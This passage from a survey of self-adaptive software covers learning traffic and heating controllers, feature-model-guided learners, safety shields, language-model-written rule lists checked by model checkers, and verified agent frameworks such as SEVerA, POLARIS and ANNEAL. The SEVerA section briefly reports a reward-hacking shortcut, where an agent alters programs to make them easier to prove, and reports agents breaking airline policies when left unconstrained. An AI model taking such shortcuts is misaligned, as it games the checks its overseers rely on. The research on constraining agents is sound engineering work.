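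Prothmann's system estimates traffic flow from the number of vehicles that get through, so it would measure about 770 vehicles an hour and could also register the blockage as a drop in traffic. The capacity check would not catch this error, because it is also based on two open lanes. A search for a new plan might then give the blocked road less green time. The same kind of error occurs when an autoscaler removes servers that are idle only because a database has jammed.

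Measured delays offer some protection against simulator errors. If the simulator underestimated a plan's delay, the predicted delay rises after each use until another plan looks better. This works only if the junction measures delay independently of the model, which requires detectors that can register queues, such as cameras or extra sensors further up the road. To avoid that expense, Prothmann suggests that junctions with fixed-time plans could use Webster's formula to estimate delay from flows and green times. But if a lane were blocked, the formula would use the wrong flow and capacity, so its delay estimates could stay low as the queue grew.

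Overestimates of delay are harder to correct than underestimates, because the junction always uses the plan with the lowest predicted delay. If the simulator overestimates the delay for a good plan, the system will probably choose another candidate, and the good plan will never become a rule. Even if it does become one, the junction may never use it, and so never collect the measurements that would correct the prediction. Occasional trials of plans that look second best could uncover some of these mistakes, but drivers would face longer delays when a trial went badly.

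The Hamburg tests provide only limited evidence on this problem. In the simulator version, the same program represented both the street and the test environment. Prothmann used different random traffic in each and gave the upper layer only information that real detectors could supply, but both simulations still used the same assumptions about how vehicles move. Prothmann also had not calibrated the models to the real junctions, because the purpose was to test the learning method.

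The version with Webster's formula is a better test, because the model that approved the plans differed from the simulated street. It still reduced delays by 14.9% and 21.2% on the third day, compared with 16.6% and 23.2% for the simulator version. Part of the small difference probably came from the simulator version's larger rule base and its extra searches on the first day. An approximate model can therefore be good enough for ordinary traffic, but the tests did not include a blocked lane or anything else that would make the formula badly wrong.

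Prothmann acknowledges that correcting a rule's prediction leaves the error in the simulator, so the next search can produce another plan with the same flaw. The thesis proposes automatic calibration as future work. The Berlin framework already updates its run-time models, which should help when a model has the right variables but the wrong values, as when a building loses heat faster than its designers assumed.

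Updating the model with new data can't add a variable that the model lacks. If someone leaves a window open and the model doesn't include windows, the update may attribute the heat loss to poor insulation. A search in that model could then accept a rule that supplies much more heat, and the room would become too hot once the window was closed. The mistake would show when the room warmed far more than the rule's timed effect predicted. Verification would not have caught it beforehand, because a proof about the model applies to the building only where the two agree.

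Rare situations are the hardest for both designs. A heating rule for −20 °C might apply on two days a year, so the system would have little data to build the model and few chances to detect a bad rule. For traffic lights, the engineers' fixed limits restrict the harm. A poor plan for an unusual event would cause queues but could not give conflicting movements a green light at the same time. A heating system would need similar protection outside the model, such as a thermostat that cuts off the boiler at a fixed temperature.

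The Berlin framework's records include the run-time models used in learning, because those models continue to change. If engineers later found that a model had ignored open windows, they could use the records to identify the rules that came from it and test them again.

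## Learning controllers confined by engineers' knowledge

The traffic and heating designs test new rules in a model before using them, but many programs have no model good enough for that. A managing system can instead learn by trying changes on the live program. Each bad trial affects real users, so engineers use what they know to restrict or order the trials.

### A tree of permitted options

A feature model is a tree of a program's options, with rules about which options can be active together. Metzger, Quinton and colleagues (2019), in *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems*, use a small web application as their example. Its tree has two branches:

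- Data logging is always on, at a minimum, medium or maximum level.
- Content discovery is optional. It can include search, recommendations, both or neither.

Another rule connects the branches. Recommendations require medium or maximum logging, because they depend on data about users.

The two branches and the five options below them make seven on/off switches, which have 2^7 = 128 possible settings. If only one logging level is active at a time, the rules leave 13:

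| Content discovery | Logging levels | Search settings | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 3 | none | 3 |
| On, without recommendations | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| On, with recommendations | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | | 13 |

The application must respond within 500 milliseconds. An engineer's adaptation rule turns off search when there are more than 1,000 users, but this may not save enough time. If it doesn't, the learner tries other valid configurations until one is fast enough, and that configuration becomes the rule's new action.

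### How the tree orders the trials

Existing learners usually pick the next configuration at random. Metzger and colleagues' learner starts from an active option at the end of a branch in the tree of options, such as recommendations, and tries the configurations that include it. It then moves to a neighbouring option on the same branch, such as search, and later to options higher up the tree. The researchers chose this order because neighbouring options are often different ways of doing the same job.

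A refined version starts with the option that appears in the most valid configurations. Search appears in five and recommendations in four, so search goes first. Metzger and colleagues illustrate this with an example they deliberately chose to favour their method, in which only minimum logging with search is fast enough. Random exploration takes six trials, the basic tree order takes five, and the refined order takes four.

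The tree is more useful when engineers change the program. If they add a more efficient logging level, they create only three new configurations, because recommendations still require medium or maximum logging. The learner finds these three by comparing the old and new trees, and tries them before the other 13. It also postpones configurations containing options that have appeared only in failures. In this example, its first trial succeeds.

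### Results on four systems

Metzger and colleagues tested these methods on the cloud resource manager CloudRM, two Berkeley databases and the LLVM compiler. In each run they picked a performance target at random from the measured configurations and counted the trials needed to reach it.

| System | Levels in tree | Valid configurations | Fewer trials with tree order | Fewer trials with tree order and model changes |
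|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudRM | 3 | 344 | 8.0% | 55.1% (migrations), 92.5% (energy) |
| Berkeley database, Java | 5 | 360 | 18.8% | 44.2% |
| LLVM | 1 | 1,024 | 0.6% | 91.8% |
| Berkeley database, C | 2 | 2,560 | 1.2% | 40.3% |

Tree order alone reduced the number of trials by 7.2% on average, and by almost nothing where the tree was shallow. Using model changes reduced it by 64.4% when the search was otherwise random and by 64.8% when combined with tree order, so nearly all of the gain came from knowing what was new.

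The targets were narrow, and random search had to try about half of all configurations to reach one. An operator who would accept any response time below 500 milliseconds would often find a suitable configuration sooner, leaving less room for improvement. For the databases and the compiler, the researchers also simulated the program's evolution by fixing some options and then releasing them one at a time, but no test involved removing an option.

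They then ran CloudRM on a recorded workload of 10,000 tasks from about a month of real use. CloudRM assigns tasks to virtual machines and sometimes migrates those machines between physical computers. Compared with random search that ignored model changes, the version that used the changes but not tree order reduced energy use by 12.0% and migrations by 74.3% on average. Energy use rose by 7.9% after the first of four changes to the program and fell by 35.5% after the last. Each trial ran for an hour and learning took 180 trials to settle after a change, so users could have a poorly configured system for a week.

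The 2019 method looked for one configuration that met a target. In *Feature Model-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Self-Adaptive Services* (2020), Metzger, Quinton and colleagues added the tree to Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. Q-learning estimates the long-term reward of each configuration in each situation. It usually uses the configuration with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores another. The tree determines most of these explorations, and a few are random so that the learner doesn't settle too early. On a cloud management service, learning was 58.8% faster when there were many configurations and 61.3% faster when the service evolved.

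People can read the tree, but it doesn't show why the learner prefers one valid configuration to another. The University of Duisburg-Essen group's web page, *Explanations for AI-based System Adaptations*, describes the models behind such adaptations as practically a black box. *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) presents a separate technique to explain them.

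The tree can also mislead the learner. If engineers rewrite the recommender to run twice as fast, the tree stays the same, so nothing prompts the learner to retry configurations that failed with the old version. An option that failed before may also work well with a new one, but the learner tries it late. This happened at several steps in the database and compiler tests, where using model changes brought no benefit or slightly slowed the search.

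### FUSION: learning what each option does

*A Learning-Based Framework for Engineering Feature-Oriented Self-Adaptive Software Systems* (Esfahani, Elkhodary and Malek, 2013) describes a framework called FUSION, which was tested on a travel-booking system with 78 options. The engineers' rules excluded all but about one in 12 billion combinations of these options, which still left some 26 trillion. Trying combinations one at a time is feasible for a few hundred, but not for that many, so FUSION learns the effect of each option and uses this to predict how untried combinations will perform.

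In a smaller example with seven options, the rules leave 48 of 128 combinations. FUSION learned a formula for the time needed to return a price quote. Without the term for one option that shortens the time, it is:

response time = −0.843 + 1.553 × L + 0.709 × A + 0.163 × L × A

L is 1 if the system keeps evidence of each transaction, and A is 1 if it authenticates every request. The result is in standard deviations from the average. Authentication alone gives −0.134, which is slightly faster than average, and both options together give 1.582, which is much slower. The formula includes the last term because the component that records transactions also handles the credentials.

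An engineer can read this formula and question any number in it. Rainbow's estimates of a tactic's effect stay the same until someone edits them, whereas FUSION updates its formulas when its predictions for the last ten decisions are off by more than 5% on average. FUSION changes the managed system only when the system misses a goal, and then considers only the options that affect that goal, which in the tests were between five and eight of the 78.

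Esfahani and colleagues simulated several unexpected conditions. In one, a database index failed, so the system had to scan a whole table to find travel agents. FUSION's response-time predictions were off by an average of 54% over the first ten decisions, but the error then fell below 5%. A conventional queueing model, which assumed a working index, was off by 80%. When random attack traffic flooded the system in another test, FUSION reduced its errors but never settled, because the traffic had no stable pattern to learn.

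FUSION acted on bad predictions during those first ten decisions. Esfahani and colleagues examined its choice to turn off authentication of every request, and found that it had predicted the direction of the effect correctly but not the size. They argue that an option's effect usually keeps the same direction. This is plausible for authentication, which almost always adds work, but less so for caching, which can slow a system that is short of memory. Esfahani and colleagues advise against using FUSION in high-risk systems that can't tolerate a period of bad predictions.

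FUSION could adjust to the index failure without a variable for indexes because the failure affected the response times it measured. However, it can only use options that engineers have supplied. If none of them rebuilds an index, FUSION can at most find the configuration that performs best without one.

### Turning a written rule into a trainable one

Engineers may want a tested rule to learn without replacing it with a general neural network. In *Attuning Adaptation Rules via a Rule-Specific Neural Network*, Bureš, Hnětynka and colleagues convert a rule into a neural network one condition at a time. In their example, a worker may enter a factory workplace from 20 minutes before the shift until 20 minutes after it, if the worker is at the right gate and has taken protective headgear from a dispenser.

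The conversion has three steps:

1. An engineer chooses which conditions can change and how far. For example, the time limits may move, but only within the period from one hour before the shift to one hour after it.
2. A program turns the rule into a small neural network. Each condition gives a value between 0 and 1, and any condition the engineer left fixed gives exactly 0 or 1.
3. The network trains on examples labelled by the original rule until it closely reproduces that rule. Later, it can also train on cases where people overrode its decisions.

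The network adds the values of the three conditions and allows entry if the total is above 2.5. A fixed headgear condition still works as a constraint, because the total can't exceed 2 for a worker without headgear, so the network refuses entry whatever it has learned about time. But if time and place each score 0.7 and headgear scores 1, the total is 2.4 and the network also refuses entry. Each condition looks more true than false in this case, so an engineer can no longer check the conditions separately.

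Bureš and colleagues compared several versions on a mixture of simulated and random cases:

| Version | Trainable numbers | Agreement with the original rule |
|---|---|---|
| General neural network | 68,353 | 99.39% |
| Two adjustable time limits | 2 | 92.87% |
| Flexible pattern of permitted times | 21 | 99.99% |
| Flexible times, places and headgear | 1,227 | 99.58% |

The version with 21 numbers disagreed with the original rule in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, compared with about 61 in 10,000 for the general network. The original rule would score 100% on this measure, so the conversion gained accuracy only relative to the general network. The experiment did not test whether further training would improve access decisions, which is the main reason to make a rule trainable.

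Bureš and colleagues say their method eliminates the black-box effect, but they did not test whether people could understand the networks. The version with two time limits is as easy to read as the original "20 minutes", but it was the least accurate. An engineer could plot the 21-number version as a curve over the day. In the version with 1,227 numbers, the three conditions still have names, but their contents are much harder to read.

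The engineer's bounds apply even when they are wrong. If a change to the train timetable means that workers arrive 90 minutes early, the network cannot learn to admit them, however much it is trained. The network may also learn from bad examples within the bounds. If supervisors often let people in early for convenience, training on those overrides could widen the permitted hours. Nobody could then trace where the new limit came from unless someone had kept the examples and the reasons for them.

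### Shields that block unsafe actions

Metzger and colleagues warn that learning by trial and error may be too risky for safety-critical systems. A shield reduces this risk by blocking actions that could break a formal safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from earlier work on shields for ordinary controllers.

One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The learner opens and closes a valve to find the water level at which heating uses the least energy. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and out at 0 to 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

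If the learner opens the valve at 94 litres, up to 6 litres could flow in before it can close the valve again, filling the tank to its limit. The shield therefore prevents the learner from opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve at 3 litres could empty the tank, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4. Between these limits, the learner can experiment freely.

The method finds such limits by treating control as a game against the environment. It builds a graph of possible situations (602 for the tank) and marks those from which the environment could cause a violation whatever the controller did. The shield blocks any action that could lead to one of them. It can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or wait for the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. If the shield replaces actions, it has to stay in place after training, because the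 learner may never have learned to avoid unsafe ones.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with its model could make that action unsafe. How many safe actions the shield blocks therefore depends on how precise the model is. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre a second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be safe, but the shield would still forbid it.

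If the model is too optimistic, the guarantee no longer holds. If a faulty valve lets in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the tank. The calculation doesn't protect against this because it counts any situation that contradicts the model as a win for the controller. A faulty level sensor could cause the same accident, since the shield would apply its limit to an incorrect reading.

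Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, report that shielding is still little used in reinforcement-learning research, although its theory is well developed. They attribute this to a lack of convenient tools and the effort of building formal models. Their Python library, TempestPy, connects shields to standard training software. It also generates the models for a collection of small grid worlds, but engineers working on other systems still have to write their own.

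TempestPy's shields can block actions based on their risk, which is the chance of reaching an unsafe state after taking the action, assuming the safest possible behaviour from then on. In one example from the paper, the shield looks 15 steps ahead and blocks actions with a risk above 5%. If every available action exceeds the limit, the shield allows only the least risky one.

A 5% limit on each action doesn't keep the total risk below 5%. The shield would allow an action with a 4% chance of an immediate accident and no later risk if the learner behaves safely afterwards. If the learner takes that action 20 times, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.96^20, or about 56%. Anyone setting the limit therefore needs to know how often the learner will face such choices.

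### The cost of forbidding a good option

In the web application, requiring at least medium logging for recommendations excludes the two configurations that combine recommendations with minimum logging, one with search and one without. Suppose engineers improve the recommender so that minimum logging is enough, but nobody updates the tree. At busy times, the site takes 520 milliseconds to respond when it runs recommendations with medium logging, but would take 470 with minimum logging. The learner turns recommendations off to stay under 500. If recommendations bring in €40 an hour and the site is busy for four hours a day, the outdated rule costs €160 a day.

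This loss is hard to detect because response times meet the target and the system follows every rule. The learner never tries the two forbidden configurations, so it never measures how well they work, just as a good signal plan goes untried when the simulator overestimates its delay.

Engineers can look for outdated rules by testing forbidden configurations on a copy of the program. This takes little effort for the web application, and a mistake would harm nobody. Raising the water tank's limit from 93 to 96 litres would be harder to justify, because the learner would gain only a little freedom and the tank could overflow if the inflow ever returned to 2 litres a second. If engineers do relax the logging rule, the method of Metzger and colleagues can quickly make use of the change, because it compares the old and new trees and has the learner try the two newly permitted configurations first.

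## Rule lists written by a language model and checked before every use

In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the whole controller as a short list of readable rules, rather than using a shield to limit a learner whose decisions nobody can read. A probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates how likely a system is to meet a requirement, then tests the list on a model of each new environment. The managing system deploys the list only if it meets every requirement.

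One of their examples is a robot that works in buildings with different maps. Engineers could have a program compute a separate controller for each building, with the same kind of guarantee, but this is slow and each controller works in only one building. A rule such as "avoid moves that could slip into the path of the moving obstacle" makes sense in every building, though it may not be good enough in some.

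### The grid world

A Markov decision process is a model of a system whose actions have uncertain results. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on anything that happened earlier.

In the main benchmark, a robot starts in the top-left corner of a square grid and must visit three goals in order. Each move goes in the chosen direction 70% of the time and slips to either side 15% of the time each. A moving obstacle patrols a fixed cycle of cells. A state records the robot's cell, the goals it has reached and the obstacle's position. The robot must meet these requirements:

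- It reaches each goal with a probability of at least 0.8.
- It does not enter a goal before the earlier ones, again with a probability of at least 0.8.
- It avoids the moving obstacle on the way to each goal with a probability of at least 0.7.

### Rules and worst cases

Each rule has a condition and an action, which is either a particular move or "any". The conditions use terms that Arya and colleagues defined for grid worlds:

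| Term | True of a move that |
|---|---|
| closer | brings the robot closer to the next goal along a shortest path |
| wall | hits a wall or leaves the grid |
| obstacle | would meet the moving obstacle |
| patrol | enters a cell on the obstacle's patrol path |
| risky | could slip onto the patrol path or into a later goal |
| early | enters a goal out of turn |

One rule permits any move that is "closer" but not "wall", "risky", "obstacle" or "early". The controller goes down the list and stops at the first rule that permits at least one move.

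A rule can permit several moves, so the model checker calculates the worst case, the lowest probability of success over every way of choosing among them. Suppose a list permits two routes to a goal, with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.75. The worst case is 0.75, so the list fails the 0.8 requirement even though the robot might have taken the better route. For an event to be avoided, such as getting caught in a game, the worst case is the highest probability of that event.

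The generation process also "freezes" each list by adding a ranking of moves. When a rule permits several moves, the deployed controller takes the highest-ranked one. The manager checks this frozen version.

### Four choices before each run

The manager has a library of stored lists, which it fills before the first run by generating lists for small training environments. When it learns which environment comes next, it goes through these options:

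1. It checks the current list and keeps it if every requirement passes.
2. Otherwise it checks the stored lists. For each one it finds the requirement with the smallest margin, and it picks the list whose smallest margin is largest. If that list passes, the manager switches to it.
3. If no stored list passes, it generates a new one, using the new environment and three of the small environments behind the best stored list. A new list that passes goes into use and into the library.
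4. If generation fails, it defers the run and records the failure. Operators can instead set a fallback that computes a controller for this environment alone.

In the paper's example, the current list has a worst-case probability of 0.793 of reaching the second goal before the third, below the required 0.8. Reading the rules would not have revealed this shortfall of 0.007. No stored list passes on this map either, so the manager generates a new one, which reaches 0.822, and deploys it.

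### How feedback changed one rule

The only numbers the language model may use in its conditions are 0 and 1, so it cannot write rules for particular cells. The model checker PRISM tests each list on the training maps. If a list fails, the language model receives a report on the states where runs most often go wrong and revises the list, for up to seven rounds. After six or eight separate attempts of this kind, a search program tries small edits to the best lists, such as dropping a rule or adding a condition.

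One early list had a 0.187 probability of avoiding the obstacle on the way to the first goal, but it needed 0.7. According to the report, 19.3% of runs failed from a single state, in which the robot was in the top row and the obstacle was about to enter the cell to its right.

| Move | Terms that applied | Chance of immediate collision |
|---|---|---|
| Up | wall, risky | 15% |
| Right | closer, patrol, obstacle | 70% |
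| Down | closer, risky | 15% |
| Left | none | none |

Rule 3 permitted only the move down, which could slip to the right and hit the obstacle. In its next answer, the model added "not risky" to rule 3. The rule no longer permits that move, so a later rule determines the action. The new condition applies on every map, not only in this cell. The report omits the best move so that the model does not write rules for single decisions. It also makes the edit easy to trace, since it lists the requirement that failed, the state and the rule responsible.

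Arya and colleagues measured how much each stage helped. The figures are the share of unseen maps on which the lists met every requirement:

| Method | Random grids | Grids with a shared layout pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The model's first list | 76.2% | 43.1% |
| Repeated fresh attempts without feedback | 77.0% | 75.0% |
| Feedback without the final small edits | 85.7% | 71.8% |
| Full method | 91.3% | 89.4% |

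Fresh attempts produced most of the improvement on the patterned grids but hardly helped on random grids, where the gain came from the feedback and edits. On average, first lists passed on at most half of the training environments shown in the model's instructions, which is a strong reason to check such rules before deploying them.

### Results on unseen environments

The researchers generated lists from small environments and tested them mostly on larger ones. The random training grids, for example, were 9 to 11 cells wide, and the test grids were up to 20. They compared the lists with decision trees learned from the best controllers for the training environments, and with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. One set of trees used raw data such as the robot's position, while the other trees and the network used the rule lists' vocabulary.

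| Controller | Random grids | Patterned grids | Pac-Man | Mars rover (two benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule lists by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91.3% | 89.4% | 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Rule lists by GPT-6 Luna | 84.9% | 68.1% | 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Rule lists by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.1% | 94.4% | 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 60.2% | 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Trees using the vocabulary | 57.7% | 59.7% | 0% | 33.3%, 0% |
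| Trees using raw data | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 100%, 100% |

The main result, about 90% on grid worlds against at most 77% for the baselines, is for Claude Haiku 5.5. The other two models also beat every baseline on average, but GPT-6 Luna's results on patterned grids varied a lot between runs. The lists averaged 17 to 46 rules, depending on the benchmark, while the trees had between 256 and 36,031 nodes.

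Because the manager never deploys a list that fails the check, a low score here means that it has to generate a new list or defer the run more often, not that robots crash.

In Pac-Man, the controller had to keep the chance of being caught by two randomly moving ghosts at or below 0.56. No controller passed in games longer than 20 steps. The test was strict, because at 50 steps the limit was only 0.009 above the lowest risk any controller could achieve. Even at 20 steps, the rule lists passed only after an extra stage forbade particular moves at particular places in the maze, which lowered the risk from 0.662 to 0.559. Those corrections are much less general than "not risky".

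In the rover benchmarks, the managed system includes an arbiter that must never grant two conflicting resources at once, and the controller's job is to make the arbiter fail. A list passes if it causes this failure with at least 95% of the highest possible probability. The perfect scores therefore show that the lists are good at exposing a fault, not that they keep a rover safe. The raw-data trees did equally well because the best actions hardly changed from one test to the next.

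### When reuse pays

Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds. On grid worlds, computing a new controller took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a list. Generating a new list took a median of 808 seconds, which was longer than computing a controller for the same environment at every size tested. Generating a list therefore saves time only if the list can be reused. On patterned grids, reuse made up for the generation time after about nine maps of 10 × 10 cells, or three of 14 × 14.

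In three hand-picked sequences totaling 36 runs, stored lists alone were enough for 30 or 31 runs, depending on the starting library. Generating new lists raised this to 34 or 35. The new lists seldom helped in later runs, because an older list usually passed the check on the same maps. The experiments therefore support keeping a small library of good lists but provide little evidence that the library improves with experience.

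The manager tried generation in 13 Pac-Man runs, and it failed in all of them. The fallback, a controller exported from PRISM, could have handled those runs. But PRISM can export a controller only when there is a single requirement, and the grid worlds have several. A robot there has to wait instead, which is safe only if waiting is harmless.

### What the guarantee leaves out

If no rule permits any move in a state, the list permits every move there. The model checker includes all those moves in the worst case, so a gap in the rules that could often cause a collision lowers the result and makes the list fail. A list with a gap in a state that the robot rarely reaches may still pass. The main danger is a state missing from the model, because the check does not cover what the robot might do there.

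As with the water tank's shield, the guarantee fails if the model is too optimistic. Suppose a route has two dangerous steps, and the model gives each a 15% chance of slipping into the obstacle. The robot then avoids the obstacle with probability 0.85² ≈ 0.72, which meets the requirement of 0.7. If the real floor is slipperier than modeled and the chance is 17% per step, the probability falls to 0.83² ≈ 0.69, which is too low. Arya and colleagues plan to check stored lists against models updated with data from operation.

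Even with a perfect model, "verified" means only that a list meets the stated thresholds. The robot may hit the obstacle in up to 30% of runs on the way to each of the three goals. Those three limits alone would allow a collision in as many as 90% of runs. A rule list for a real building would need much stricter thresholds.

People also wrote the vocabulary. On random grids, adding it raised the decision trees' coverage from 1.2% to 57.7%, closing 63% of the gap to the best rule lists. If some corridors were slippery and the model included them, the checker could detect that a list was failing there, but the language model would have no term for "slippery" with which to write a better rule. MYCIN's rules similarly had no term for death. Arya and colleagues want language models to write the vocabulary too.

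Language models could also help build the environment model. Li and colleagues list translating plain descriptions into formal models as one use of language models in adaptive systems. This would save engineers a lot of work, but a mistranslation would put an error into the model that the guarantee depends on.

### Revising a rule to fit recorded outcomes

A language model can also revise rules that people or other programs have written. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) does this for rules that define when an automated car is operating safely. The model must follow a fixed grammar, and a program checks each revision against recorded simulations (198 in the main experiment). This check is closer to the replay tests in a later section than to a proof.

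In their example, a rule approves situations in which the car is moving and the vehicle in front is less than 5 units away. One simulated run failed at 4.2 units and a nearby one passed at 4.0, so the model tightened the limit to 4.1. The new rule fits both runs, but it still approves a gap of half a unit and doesn't approve a gap of 50. An engineer would probably object to that, but a grammar check can't detect the problem. Gaaloul and colleagues warn that revisions can overfit the observed outcomes, and they treat a revised rule as a hypothesis, not as permission to operate in more situations.

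### SEVerA: hard requirements with a proved fallback

Arya and colleagues calculate probabilities for one environment at a time, whereas *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent satisfies certain requirements for every valid input. A language model writes the agent as a program, and the system repeatedly improves the program and, where possible, trains the models inside it. Users supply hard constraints, which every output must satisfy, and a score that the system tries to increase.

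In one task, the agent adds annotations to programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, so that the checker can prove the programs correct. The agent could raise its score by changing a program into one that is easier to prove, so the hard constraint allows it only to add annotations.

SEVerA puts a wrapper around every call to a language model, with a written contract for the output:

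1. The wrapper requests an output and checks it against the contract.
2. If the output fails, the wrapper returns the conditions that it violated and requests another, up to five times in total in the tests.
3. If all of them fail, the wrapper runs a fallback, a simple program that Dafny has already proved will satisfy the contract. In the annotation task, it returns the original program unchanged.

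Dafny then uses the contracts to prove that the whole agent satisfies the hard constraints. The proof holds whatever the language model produces, so further training cannot invalidate it.

| Task | Success, best earlier method | Success, SEVerA | Violations, earlier method | SEVerA runs ending in fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotating programs (HumanEvalDafny) | 86.9% | 97.0% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
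| Annotating programs (DafnyBench) | 81.6% | 89.1% | 8.2% | 7.9% |
| Customer service, retail | 42.2% | 53.6% | 0% | 15.6% |
| Customer service, airline | 39.4% | 52.6% | 0% | 21.6% |
| Writing mathematical expressions | 44.7% | 66.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

SEVerA had no violations on any task. In a further task, finding formulas that fit noisy data, it produced a verified program in 33 of 35 cases. The fallback keeps the agent within its constraints but rarely completes the task. Used alone, it succeeded at most 5.4% of the time, except on DafnyBench, where it succeeded 29.3% of the time because some programs need no new annotations.

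The constraints also seem to have improved the agents. Without them, the same system broke the airline's policies in 25.5% of conversations and resolved only 44.7% of requests. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the constraints ruling out shortcuts and pushing the search towards better programs. But only about 38 of the airline benchmark's 50 conversations remained for testing, so SEVerA's lead over the best earlier method is about five conversations.

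SEVerA does not verify the users' checkers or their stated assumptions. If the airline's policy checker omitted a refund rule, an agent could break that rule and its proof would still be valid. For an unanticipated request, the proof ensures that the agent obeys the written constraints, but not that it helps the customer.

### Letting the language model choose the adaptation

Other designs use a language model to make decisions while the system is running. In *Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Kara, Mate and colleagues compared this approach with rules written by experts, on a sensor network and on a simulated computer network infected with malware. The rules took about 2 milliseconds per decision. Models that handled the analysis and planning steps of a MAPE-K loop took 1 to 9 seconds, and models that ran the whole loop as agents took 11 to 45 seconds.

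Safety checks rejected between 5.6% and 90% of the actions that the models proposed, mostly for breaking known limits such as a maximum transmission power. The models still made some useful trade-offs. With one agent, the sensor network lost 6.5% of its data packets, compared with 11.4% under the experts' rules, but used about 12% more energy. All the models were small enough to run on one workstation, so larger ones might break fewer limits. Kara and colleagues conclude that language models can't simply replace good rules and are more useful where nobody has written any. They suggest having models write rules for an ordinary loop to run, which would avoid the delay at each decision.

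*POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) combines fixed rules with a language model. In an emergency, a fast controller follows simple written rules, such as reducing optional web content when responses become too slow. At other times, a language model examines past events, predicts the effects of possible changes and proposes one. A verifier must approve each action before it takes effect.

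A second language model reviews the results and edits the first one's instructions. In the paper's example, it detects that emergencies tend to follow when servers reach about 80% of capacity, so it lowers the danger threshold in the instructions from 0.90 to 0.80, and the system then adds a server earlier. A person can read the edit, but the verifier checks only the resulting actions. In the experiments, it checked them only against fixed limits, such as a maximum of three servers, although the design allows for a model checker.

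On a simulated website, the best version of POLARIS scored 5,445 for total utility. Cobra, a controller that plans with a mathematical model, scored 5,378, and the better of two simple rule-based controllers scored 2,647. POLARIS's small lead over Cobra came with more late responses, 6.2% against 3.3%. Editing the instructions seemed to help, since removing the editor from a version with a different language model cut utility from 5,294 to 3,904 and raised late responses from 6.0% to 18.2%. Each proposal took about 7.5 seconds, so the system still needed its fast rules for emergencies.

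Pandey and colleagues present POLARIS as a way to handle "unknown unknowns", but they tested it on a standard recording of web traffic and a standard set of images. *Accepted Papers* (2026), from SEAMS, the main conference on self-adaptive systems, lists POLARIS as a short paper, a category for work without a mature evaluation. Testing whether it can handle unknown unknowns would require a fault or event that neither the instructions nor the predictive model had covered.

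## ANNEAL: repairing an agent's written procedures under fixed vetoes

In POLARIS, a language model edits another model's instructions, and a verifier checks only the actions that follow. *ANNEAL* (Hakim, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks the edit itself. Its agent carries out tasks such as travel bookings and online orders. The agent's language model never changes, and the agent learns by editing a graph of written procedures that its planner consults for every task.

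When a step fails, many language-model agents try something else but keep the procedure that caused the failure, so they repeat the mistake on the next task. ANNEAL is meant to correct the procedure.

### Operators and patches

An operator is one step that the planner can put into a plan, such as booking a hotel. It has a name, parameters, preconditions that must hold before the step can run, effects that the step should have, and a cost. A patch is a proposed change to an operator. ANNEAL permits three kinds:

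- It can add a precondition.
- It can refine an effect, when the step does something other than what the operator states.
- It can update a tool schema, the format in which the agent calls an outside service. This helps when the service renames a field, for example.

ANNEAL can also check the preconditions of the next three steps before acting and replace a step that would fail. This rescues the current task but leaves the stored operator unchanged.

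### A failed hotel booking

In the paper's main example, a user asks for a hotel in San Francisco for 10–12 April and a flight from Newark. The booking service refuses the user's corporate card, because company policy blocks such cards from 10 to 15 April. The hotel operator required only an available room and a payment method. Both conditions held, so this was a misfire. ANNEAL responds in six stages:

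1. **Locate.** It rates all 12 operators on how likely each is to have caused the failure, using the tool's log and the changes in the recorded state. The hotel operator comes first, with 0.92.
2. **Propose.** It gives the language model GPT-4o-mini the operator, the error message and at most ten relevant facts. The model must return one of the three permitted edits in a fixed format, and a parser rejects anything else. Here the model adds a precondition that the card is not blocked on the dates of the stay.
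3. **Score.** It combines four ratings of the patch into one number, here about 0.83.
4. **Veto.** It applies two checks that can stop the patch whatever its score. Neither does.
5. **Try.** It runs the patched operator on a few cases in a sandbox, where mistakes have no outside effects. The patch passes five out of five.
6. **Commit or roll back.** It stores the patch with its provenance and the steps needed to undo it. A patch that failed the trial would go no further.

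ANNEAL then plans again. The new precondition rules out the corporate card, so the planner uses a personal one and the booking succeeds. The whole process takes 1 minute 47 seconds.

The patch excludes one card but doesn't determine which card replaces it. If the replacement is an employee's own card, the employee might object to paying for a business trip, and preventing that charge would take another rule. The precondition also needs current information about which cards are blocked and when. The error message supplied this for one trip, but later bookings need another source that keeps it up to date.

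### How ANNEAL scores a patch

Each of the four ratings lies between 0 and 1:

score = 0.40 × plausibility + 0.25 × consistency + 0.25 × utility − 0.10 × risk

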